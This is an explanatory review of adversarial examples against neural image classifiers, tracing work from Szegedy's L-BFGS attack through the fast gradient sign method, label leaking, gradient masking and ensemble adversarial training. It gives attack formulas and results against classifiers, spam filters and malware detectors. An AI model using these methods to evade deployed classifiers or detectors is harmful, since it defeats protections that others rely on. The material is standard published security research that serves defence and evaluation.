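# Adversarial training and other defences of neural image classifiers against adversarial examples

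## Image classifiers and the attacks considered

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a digital image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "truck" or "the digit 7". Since about 2012 the best classifiers have been neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too slight for a person to notice can make such a network misclassify an image. An input slightly altered to make a model misclassify it is called an adversarial example. Researchers have since proposed many defences, most of which failed against more careful attacks. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns, has held up better than the other defences, though it too has proved less robust than its inventors first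 measured.

### From pixels to a prediction

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image h pixels high and w pixels wide has h × w numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A colour image has three times as many, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) follows the usual convention of scaling every value to lie between 0 and 1. Image files commonly store each value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, so the smallest change such a file can record is 1/255, or about 0.004, on this scale. The list is a vector, written x, and the attacker changes the image by adding a second vector of the same length, written δ.

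Three datasets supply most of the test images in this literature. MNIST consists of greyscale handwritten digits in ten classes, with 28 × 28 pixels (784 values) per image. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 values) in ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs, which researchers resize to suit the network, often to 299 × 299 pixels (268,203 values). Most work on attacks and defences has used CIFAR-10. Its images are small enough to make computationally intensive training methods practical, and no defence has come near perfect robustness on them.

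From x the network computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ))

Here m is the number of classes. The softmax values are all positive and add up to 1, and the predicted class is the one with the largest value. Suppose there are three classes, cat, dog and frog, and a photograph of a cat produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the predicted class is "cat".

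A loss function measures how wrong an answer is. Classifiers normally use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For the cat photograph, that probability is about 0.67 and the loss is about 0.41. If the logits for "cat" and "dog" were swapped, the probability of "cat" would fall to 0.24, the loss would rise to 1.41, and the classifier would answer "dog". The loss is zero when the correct class has a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

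### One loss, two gradients

A gradient lists, for each number in some set, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Training takes the gradient with respect to the weights and moves every weight a little way against it, so that the loss falls, and repeats this over many images. An attacker leaves the weights alone, takes the gradient with respect to the pixel values, and moves the pixels so that the loss rises. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, put the two problems side by side:

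training: minimise loss(θ, x, y) over the weights θ

attack: maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over the changes δ in a permitted set Δ

In both lines, y is the correct label. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradients for training by working backwards through a network's layers, also computes the input gradient efficiently, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). With one forward pass and one backward pass, the attacker can find out, for each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, whether raising or lowering it slightly will worsen the classifier's prediction, and by how much.

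Ordinary training seeks a low average loss on images from the same source as the training set, but does not try to limit the loss on the worst image near each one. Mądry and colleagues conclude that nobody should have expected a network to withstand an adversary it was not trained to resist.

### Measuring the size of a change

The permitted set Δ has to keep the attacker from simply replacing the cat with a dog. Researchers nearly always define it by a norm, a rule that assigns a single size to the vector δ, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size the attacker may use. For p of 1 or more the ℓp norm is

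‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and the norm approaches the size of that entry, which is the ℓ∞ norm. ℓ0 counts changes and is not strictly a norm. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a colour pixel counts once whether one or all three of its values have changed. Other researchers count the values separately.

The table applies each measure to the same perturbation, one in which every value of a CIFAR-10 image moves by exactly 8/255.

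| Norm | What it measures | Size of this perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any value | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length of the change | about 1.74 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | about 96.4 |
| ℓ0 | number of pixels changed | 1,024 |

The standard ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Each of an image's 3,072 values can change by up to eight brightness levels in either direction, about 3% of the full range. If every value changes by the full amount, the perturbation's Euclidean length is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

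*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, also ranks CIFAR-10 models under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. That is less than a third of the Euclidean length of 1.74 that the ℓ∞ budget allows, but an attacker may use all of it to move a single value by half the full range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Neither permitted set contains the other, and a defence built for one norm need not protect against attacks in another. The Euclidean length that an ℓ∞ budget allows also grows with the number of values in the image. For ImageNet the leaderboard halves the ℓ∞ budget to 4/255, but on an image of 299 × 299 pixels this still allows a length of about 8.1.

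### What the attacker wants and knows

A budget is one part of a threat model, which describes the attacker a defence is meant to stop. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask researchers to specify the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge for every defence, because a robustness claim without them is either untestable or refuted by a trivial attack.

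A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a particular wrong class that the attacker chose in advance. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, so on ImageNet it may be enough to turn one breed of dog into another. Untargeted attacks are easier, so they are a more demanding test of a defence. The success rate of a targeted attack depends on how the target is chosen, and rates from different papers are comparable only if the target was chosen in the same way. Carlini and Wagner reported results for a random target, the easiest wrong class and the hardest wrong class in each experiment.

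A white-box attacker knows the network, its weights and every detail of the defence. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals, but some can submit images and read the class probabilities, while others see only the final label, have a limited number of queries, or hold a copy of the training data. Even a black-box attacker with little information can often train a substitute network, use full knowledge of it to make adversarial examples, and submit those to the target. This works because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transfer. Carlini and Wagner gave this as their reason for assuming white-box access.

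Carlini and colleagues defend the same assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. A defence may still have a secret, like a cryptographic key, provided that the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to the network's output does not, since an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers under the same budget, but the reverse does not follow.

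### What a successful or failed attack proves

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. An image misclassified without an attack counts as a failure in both, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged the results of the 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and found a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. For the 20 models on the ℓ2 leaderboard, the means were 91.79% and 76.36%, so a robust accuracy is hard to interpret without its norm and budget.

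A classifier's measured robustness also depends on the attack. Its true robustness is the share of images for which no permitted change causes an error, and computing that share exactly requires ruling out every such change. With 8-bit values and a budget of 8/255, each value in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 possible settings, so a single image can have about 10^3780 permitted versions. Some methods are faster than enumeration, but Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks and that exact methods do not scale to large models.

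Random sampling is not a substitute for a gradient-based attack when testing a classifier. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an attacker who follows the gradient searches for it deliberately.

The remaining option is to attack the classifier, which gives an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Suppose an attack on 1,000 test images leaves the classifier correct on 600. Its robust accuracy on those images is then at most 60%, because the attack found a permitted change that causes an error on each of the other 400. The experiment doesn't prove that the classifier is robust on the 600. They may have no adversarial examples, or the attack may have used too few steps, steps of the wrong size, or gradients that the defence had made useless. A stronger attack gives a tighter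 bound. If one breaks 350 of the 600, the bound drops to 25%.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. If a proof shows that no change within the budget alters the correct answer for 200 of the 1,000 images, robust accuracy is at least 20%, whatever attacks people invent. Researchers call this proven share the certified accuracy. Croce and colleagues leave it off their leaderboard because such proofs often greatly understate robustness, especially for networks that were not trained for certification. Carlini and colleagues stress that proofs also usually cover only a specific set of test images and offer no guarantee for new ones.

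Carlini and colleagues call robustness "a negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, while the attacker has to find only one that does. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security (2018)* argues that a strong defence must withstand both existing and future attacks within its threat model. Limiting the requirement to the threat model protects defenders from unfair refutation. If they claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of length up to 1.5, an attack that needs a longer change does not disprove the claim, though it may show that the defence is of little practical use.

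### Norms as stand-ins for perception

Researchers use the ℓ∞ norm as a proxy for whether two pictures look alike, but Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity". *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem? (2022)* gives the example of rotating or shifting a photograph slightly, which makes almost no difference to a viewer but changes most of the pixel values and so produces a large distance in an ℓp norm. It also points out that a change that is small in the norm can make a large difference to a viewer if it removes an important edge.

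An experiment in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) suggests that no choice of p would fix this. In it, 42 people strengthened a change to a photograph step by step until they could just notice it. The median participant noticed a change to 288 red values in a picture of a cat at a strength of 62 brightness levels when the values were scattered at random, but at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. Two changes that alter the same number of values by the same amount have the same size in every ℓp norm, so no such norm can account for the difference. Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because earlier papers had.

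The ℓp norms are worth keeping because they are precise, which lets different groups test the same claim. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness within an ℓp budget does not imply robustness to realistic threats, but they think a model that lacks the first kind of robustness almost certainly lacks the second.

A budget must also be small enough that the original label stays correct, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is sometimes too large. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a strong adversarially trained network on the 10,000 test images and collected the 2,629 that it got wrong. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, then tried to label them. Based on their answers, 727 of the altered images no longer showed a recognisable example of the original class, and some of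 these clearly showed an object of another class. Assuming that people would correctly label every image that the network got right, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the full attacked set at about 90%. The estimate is rough because all three raters belonged to the research team. Even so, a classifier could score 100% on this test only by giving the original label to some images in which people see something else.

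## How adversarial examples were found

Researchers were fooling simpler classifiers for years before anyone tried to fool a network that recognises photographs. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) attacked naive Bayes, then the standard spam filter. The filter gives each word a weight according to how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights for a message, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. A spammer who knows the weights can add the words that count most strongly towards legitimate mail. The filter missed 94 of 481 unaltered spam messages, but it missed all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. A second filter, which anticipated the additions, missed only 93. But when both sides kept adapting, its performance swung between two levels and never settled.

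Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter's weights. They compared public collections of ordinary English and of spam to choose words to add to spam messages. Adding 150 or fewer of these words got half of the blocked messages past either of two filters. If the spammer could send test messages to the filter, 30 words were enough.

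These filters were linear, meaning that they compared a weighted sum with a threshold. Some researchers expected nonlinear classifiers to be safer. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), describes a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Its designers tested it with attacks of their own, and the most aggressive one succeeded on only 0.025% of the files. Biggio and Roli point out that this attack suited linear classifiers and revealed little about what a better attack could do.

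Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used a better attack that followed the gradient, changing a malicious sample step by step in whichever direction most reduced the classifier's "malicious" score. Whenever the sample strayed too far from the original, they moved it back to the edge of the permitted region. They tried this on small neural networks and on support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. The PDF detectors they attacked counted keywords in each file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Five to ten additions nearly always got a file past a linear support vector machine. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker had only a substitute classifier, trained on 100 files that the target had labelled, which was an early demonstration of transfer.

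The neural networks at first seemed much more robust. Their scores were almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that moved each sample towards known legitimate files, far more samples evaded detection. The apparent robustness came from a weakness in the attack, an early case of what researchers now call gradient masking.

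Biggio and colleagues also altered an image of a handwritten 3 so that a linear classifier labelled it a 7, with the total change limited to 5,000 grey levels across 784 pixels. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that deep networks for classifying photographs fail under far smaller changes. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team wanted to learn which features of an image a network relies on, rather than to study security, so they searched for the smallest change that would alter its output. They expected a different background or a reshaped object, but the changes they found were almost invisible. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, credit Szegedy's team with the term "adversarial example" and see the requirement that the change be minimal as the main difference from the earlier work, in which a spammer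 might alter every character of an email.

### The search for the smallest change

Let x be an image with m values, r the change to it, f(x) the class that the network outputs, and l the target class. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to solve this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The last condition, called a box constraint, keeps every value within the range of a real image. The condition on the class is awkward, because the output jumps from one class to another and offers no gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss for the target class, which falls smoothly as the network comes to favour l:

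minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here |r| is the size of the change and c is a positive number that sets how much weight size gets relative to success. For each value of c they solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm. It uses the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it choose better steps than it could from the current gradient alone.

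The remaining task is to choose c. The paper asks for the smallest c that produces the target class, but this cannot be meant literally, because a smaller c makes large changes cheaper. Suppose that c₁ is less than c₂, that r₁ and r₂ are the best changes for each, and that L₁ and L₂ are the corresponding losses. Since each change is the best for its own c,

c₁|r₁| + L₁ ≤ c₁|r₂| + L₂ and c₂|r₂| + L₂ ≤ c₂|r₁| + L₁

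Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the losses leaves (c₂ − c₁)|r₂| ≤ (c₂ − c₁)|r₁|, so r₂ is no longer than r₁. The search must therefore find the largest c at which the attack still succeeds. If c multiplied the loss instead of the distance, the search would look for the smallest such c. Carlini and Wagner restate the attack with the squared length and describe the aim as finding the c that gives the closest adversarial example, for instance by repeatedly halving the interval that contains this c.

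In a simple example of the search, with two classes and a single pixel, the target's logit starts 1 below that of the correct class and gains 10 on it for each unit of r, so the classification changes at r = 0.1. With c = 6 the best r is about 0.06, and the attack fails. The attack succeeds with c = 4 and c = 1, but the best r is larger than necessary, at about 0.14 and 0.32 respectively. Halving the interval between 4 and 6 gives c = 5, for which the best r is exactly 0.1.

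The method would find the closest adversarial example if the loss were convex, meaning that it had no separate valleys in which the optimiser could get stuck. A neural network's loss is not convex, so there may be a closer example than the one L-BFGS finds.

### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every image they tried on every network they studied. In the best-known demonstration, they altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness levels. Distortion here is the root-mean-square change in pixel values, which equals the ℓ2 length of the change divided by the square root of the number of values.

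For MNIST they measured the average distortion needed to reduce each model's accuracy on its training images to zero. A 100-100-10 network has two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs, while the linear classifiers have no hidden layers. Weight decay penalises large weights during training, with strength λ. The autoencoder model classifies digits from features that a network learned by reconstructing its input.

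| Model | Error on unaltered test images | Average distortion | ℓ2 length (distortion × 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| 100-100-10 network | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| 200-200-10 network | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

Strong weight decay more than doubled the distortion needed to fool a linear classifier, but it also nearly tripled the ordinary error rate.

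Random changes did far less harm than adversarial ones, even when they were much larger, so the direction of a change evidently mattered much more than its size. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times the distortion of the adversarial examples, made the digits hard for a person to read, but accuracy was still 51%.

### Transfer between models

Szegedy and colleagues next tested the examples made for one model on the others. In this selection from their results, each row is one set of altered images, and each column shows how often a model misclassified them.

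| Images altered for | Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 100-100-10 | 200-200-10 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| 100-100-10 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-200-10 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 15.6% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

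Images altered for the 200-200-10 network, with an average distortion of 0.065, cause a 20.3% error rate in the 100-100-10 network. Larger noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, causes no errors in that network. Images altered for the 100-100-10 network cause an error rate of only 6.6% in the 200-200-10 network, and the autoencoder model correctly classifies nearly all the images altered for the other models in this table. The linear classifier misclassifies 6.7% of the unaltered training images, so its other error rates need to be compared with that baseline.

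All of these models learned from the same images, so they might have picked up the same quirks from them. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained a 100-100-10 network and a 123-456-10 network on one half, and another 100-100-10 network on the other. Then they altered test images to fool the first network. The 123-456-10 network, trained on the same half, misclassified 26.2% of the altered images. The network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%, compared with 2.1% of unaltered test images, so little of the effect carried over with alterations of this size.

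When they kept the direction of each alteration but increased the average distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1, error rates rose to 98% for the 123-456-10 network and 43% for the network trained on the other half. Noise of that size left both error rates below 3%. A minimal adversarial example only just crosses the boundary of the network it was made for, so a network with a slightly different boundary can still classify it correctly. In a related objection to testing security with minimal changes, Biggio and Roli argue that a real attacker would use the whole available budget to make the wrong answer as confident as possible.

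### The pockets hypothesis

Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that networks with such low test error could misclassify images very close to almost every test image. They suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of very low probability, scattered so densely that there is one near every image. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which appear in every interval on the number line even though a number drawn at random from the interval has zero probability of being rational. Similarly, test images and random noise would almost never land in a pocket, while an optimiser could find one every time.

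The comparison cannot be exact. A network's logits vary continuously with its input, so every image that it clearly misclassifies is surrounded by a small region of images that it also misclassifies. More important, several of the paper's own results are evidence against small pockets. A linear classifier divides the space of images into ten regions with flat boundaries, so it has no pockets, yet the linear classifier with the weakest weight decay was about as easy to fool as the deep networks. If adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets, increasing the distortion from 0.06 to 0.1 should also have moved many of them out the other side, but the attacked networks still misclassified 100% of them. It is also unclear why networks trained on different images would have pockets in the same places.

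Flat boundaries can also explain why noise is harmless. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel has a total length of about 2.8 on an MNIST image, but its component in any one direction is typically only 0.1. A flat boundary 1.7 away is therefore 17 standard deviations from the image, but a deliberate change of length 1.7 towards it reaches it. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, record a similar suggestion by David Choi that most points in a very high-dimensional space might lie close to some decision boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues later moved images steadily along the gradient's sign and found broad, continuous stretches of adversarial examples, which they attributed to networks behaving too much like linear classifiers.

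Szegedy and colleagues also looked for a cause in the weights. For each layer of AlexNet, they computed an upper bound on how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. The smallest bound was 2.75, for the first layer, and the largest was 11, for the fifth. The product of all eight is about 790,000. A small product would have ruled out large effects from small changes to the image. As they acknowledged, the large product does not prove that such effects occur, because a real change need not reach the bound in any layer. They proposed penalising large bounds during training but did not test the idea.

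### The first training on adversarial examples

The paper also contains the first attempt to train a deep network on its own adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of these examples for a 100-100-10 MNIST network, mixed it into the training set, and continually replaced a random part of it with new examples generated using the current weights. Each layer had a separate pool. For a hidden layer, they altered the layer's output instead of the image and used the result to train the layers above. They saw an improvement only when they included these hidden-layer examples, and those from the higher layers seemed to help most.

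The network's test error on unaltered images fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for networks of the same size trained with weight decay alone and about 1.3% for those trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain over dropout was little more than ten of MNIST's 10,000 test images. Szegedy and colleagues were testing whether training on adversarial examples improves ordinary accuracy, and did not report how well the trained network withstood a new attack.

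The main obstacle to larger experiments was the amount of computation L-BFGS required. Each example needs a full optimisation, with many forward and backward passes through the network, and the search over c repeats that optimisation several times. If one optimisation takes 20 passes and the search tries ten values of c, a single adversarial example takes as much computation as 200 ordinary training steps on one image. The examples also go out of date as the weights change, so new ones have to be generated throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues give the amount of computation as one reason nobody had shown that training on adversarial examples could beat dropout on a leading benchmark.

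## The fast gradient sign method and the first practical adversarial training

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow L-BFGS search with an attack that needs only one gradient computation. They derived it from their view that neural networks behave too much like linear classifiers.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. A change η to the image moves the score by w·η. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving every value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

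η = ε·sign(w), so that w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n

Here n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.05 and ε is 8/255, changing each value moves the score by only about 0.0016, but together the changes move it by 4.8. If the classifier has two classes and turns its score into a probability with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), that is enough to lower the probability of the correct class from 92% to 8%.

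If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The change in the score then has a standard deviation of ε × 0.05 × √3072, or about 0.09, so the deliberate change has 55 times the effect of a typical random change of the same ℓ∞ size. For weights of a given size, the deliberate effect grows in proportion to n and the random effect only to √n, so the gap widens as images get larger.

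Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close to it, because designers choose units that behave linearly in order to make training easier. For a small change η, the loss is then approximately

loss(θ, x + η, y) ≈ loss(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓloss(θ, x, y)

This is the linear problem again, with the gradient in place of w, and it has the same solution:

η = ε·sign(∇ₓloss(θ, x, y))

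The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size. If the first three entries are 0.3, −0.002 and 0.1, the attack changes the first three pixel values by +ε, −ε and +ε. It then clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a linear softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, to 89.4%. The maxout network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. A budget of 0.25 is large, but Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by noting that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits.

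The linear explanation also accounts for transfer between networks. If networks trained on the same data all resemble the linear classifier learned from it, they should make the same mistakes. When an image altered to fool the maxout network also fooled the linear softmax classifier, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near a stored template and is far from linear, agreed with the maxout network on 54.3% of the images that both misclassified. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that linearity does not explain every mistake that transfers.

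### The exact loss for logistic regression

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM is not an approximation. The gradient's sign is the same everywhere, so one step finds the most damaging change of size ε. With labels y of 1 or −1 and ζ(z) = log(1 + exp(z)), the ordinary loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where b is a constant that the classifier learns. The worst change is −yε·sign(w), which lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁. Substituting it gives the adversarial loss:

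ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

The formula printed in the paper puts y outside a bracket that also contains ε‖w‖₁, which is correct only for y = 1.

This loss resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the ordinary loss, but the adversarial penalty is inside ζ, so it fades once the classifier is right by a wide margin. For a fixed margin y(w·x + b), the adversarial loss rises with ‖w‖₁ at a rate of ε·σ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)). In the earlier example ε‖w‖₁ is 4.8, so the rate is 94% of its maximum, ε, for an image with a margin of 2, and only 0.5% for one with a margin of 10. With weight decay, the rate is λ for both images.

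With several classes, weight decay is even more pessimistic, because its penalty corresponds to an attacker who can push every class score in the worst direction at once, which a single change usually cannot do. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained maxout networks on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25. But when they applied ℓ1 weight decay to the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training set, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

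### Training on one-step examples

For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss under FGSM:

α·loss(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·loss(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓloss(θ, x, y)), y), with α = 0.5

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy recomputed the adversarial examples at every training step, so they always targeted the current weights. Computing the attack takes only one extra forward and backward pass per batch.

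Like Szegedy's team, Goodfellow and his colleagues were interested in accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on unaltered MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and chose when to stop training by its error on adversarial validation images. The average error over five runs was 0.782%, compared with 1.14% for a network of that size without adversarial training. This was the best published result for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, though it was statistically indistinguishable from the previous best, 0.79%.

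The network also became more robust. Its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. Training on random noise barely helped. The error rate under FGSM was 86.2% for networks trained with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and 90.4% for those trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Such noise has, on average, no component along the gradient, so it rarely gives the network a difficult example to learn from.

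The 17.9% figure measures resistance to the same one-step attack used in training. Over the next few years, the main question about one-step training was whether the network could withstand a different attack.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet with Inception v3, a large image classifier. In each batch of 32 images they replaced 16 with adversarial versions. They drew ε at random for each image, up to 16 on the 0–255 brightness scale, because networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to perturbations of that size.

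When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones. The table compares this with the results for an attack that takes one step towards the class to which the network gives the lowest probability.

| Attack used for training and testing | Unaltered | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
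| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The attack raised accuracy from 76.6% to 88.7%, when it should have lowered it. Kurakin and colleagues call the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, and the change is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from it. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. They recommend attacks that do not use the true label, such as those that use the network's own prediction instead. They also re-examined the MNIST network of 2014 and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, too few to have been noticed among the much more numerous errors.

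Avoiding the true label removed the leak but did not make the networks robust to stronger attacks. A network trained on one-step examples aimed at the least likely class had an accuracy of 73.9% under the same attack with a budget of 16/255. When the attack took many small steps instead, accuracy was 1.5%, hardly better than the 0.7% of an ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues also found that multi-step examples transfer poorly between networks. Since the trained network resisted the one-step examples that did transfer, they concluded that it had some indirect protection against black-box attackers.

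### How a network can mislead a one-step attack

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues showed that much of the apparent resistance came from gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Training against a one-step attack lowers the loss at the single point the attack reaches. A network can lower that loss by becoming robust, so that no permitted change causes a high loss, or by bending its loss surface near each image so that the gradient sends the attack in a harmless direction.

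An example with one pixel shows how slight the bend can be. Let δ be the change in brightness levels, with a budget of 8, and suppose that the loss is 0.5 + 0.05δ. The slope is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = 8, where the loss is 0.9. Now suppose that training adds a small ripple:

loss(δ) = 0.5 + 0.05δ − 0.1δ·exp(−δ²)

The ripple never changes the loss by more than 0.043, and it is almost gone by δ = 3. But the slope at δ = 0 is now −0.05, so FGSM moves to δ = −8, where the loss is 0.1. The dangerous point at δ = 8 still has a loss of 0.9. The network appears to have become very robust during training, because training uses only the point that FGSM reaches. An attacker who first moves one level in either direction finds a positive slope again and reaches the dangerous point.

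Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of curvature in the ImageNet network that Kurakin's team had trained. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack achieved about 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found, but on the adversarially trained network it achieved only 7%. The adversarially trained network's gradient was longer on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 compared with 0.10), but it pointed in an unhelpful direction for the attack.

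They first moved each pixel value at random by +ε/2 or −ε/2 to get past the curvature, then took a gradient step of size ε/2 from there. The table gives error rates for a budget of 16/256. All the attacks aim at the least likely class.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, computed on Inception v4 and transferred | 43.8% | 36.3% |
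| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Adding the random step raised the adversarially trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. This was even more effective than adding a second gradient step, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. Examples transferred from another network also caused more errors than examples computed on the network itself, which undermined the earlier conclusion about black-box attackers. The MNIST network of 2014 had shown a slight form of the same pattern, with an error rate of 19.6% on examples transferred from an undefended network and 17.9% on examples computed on itself.

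### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training to reduce the network's influence over the attack. The adversarial examples come sometimes from the network being trained and sometimes from other networks with fixed weights. Changing the trained network's loss surface doesn't weaken the examples made on fixed networks, so the network can reduce its loss on them only by classifying them correctly.

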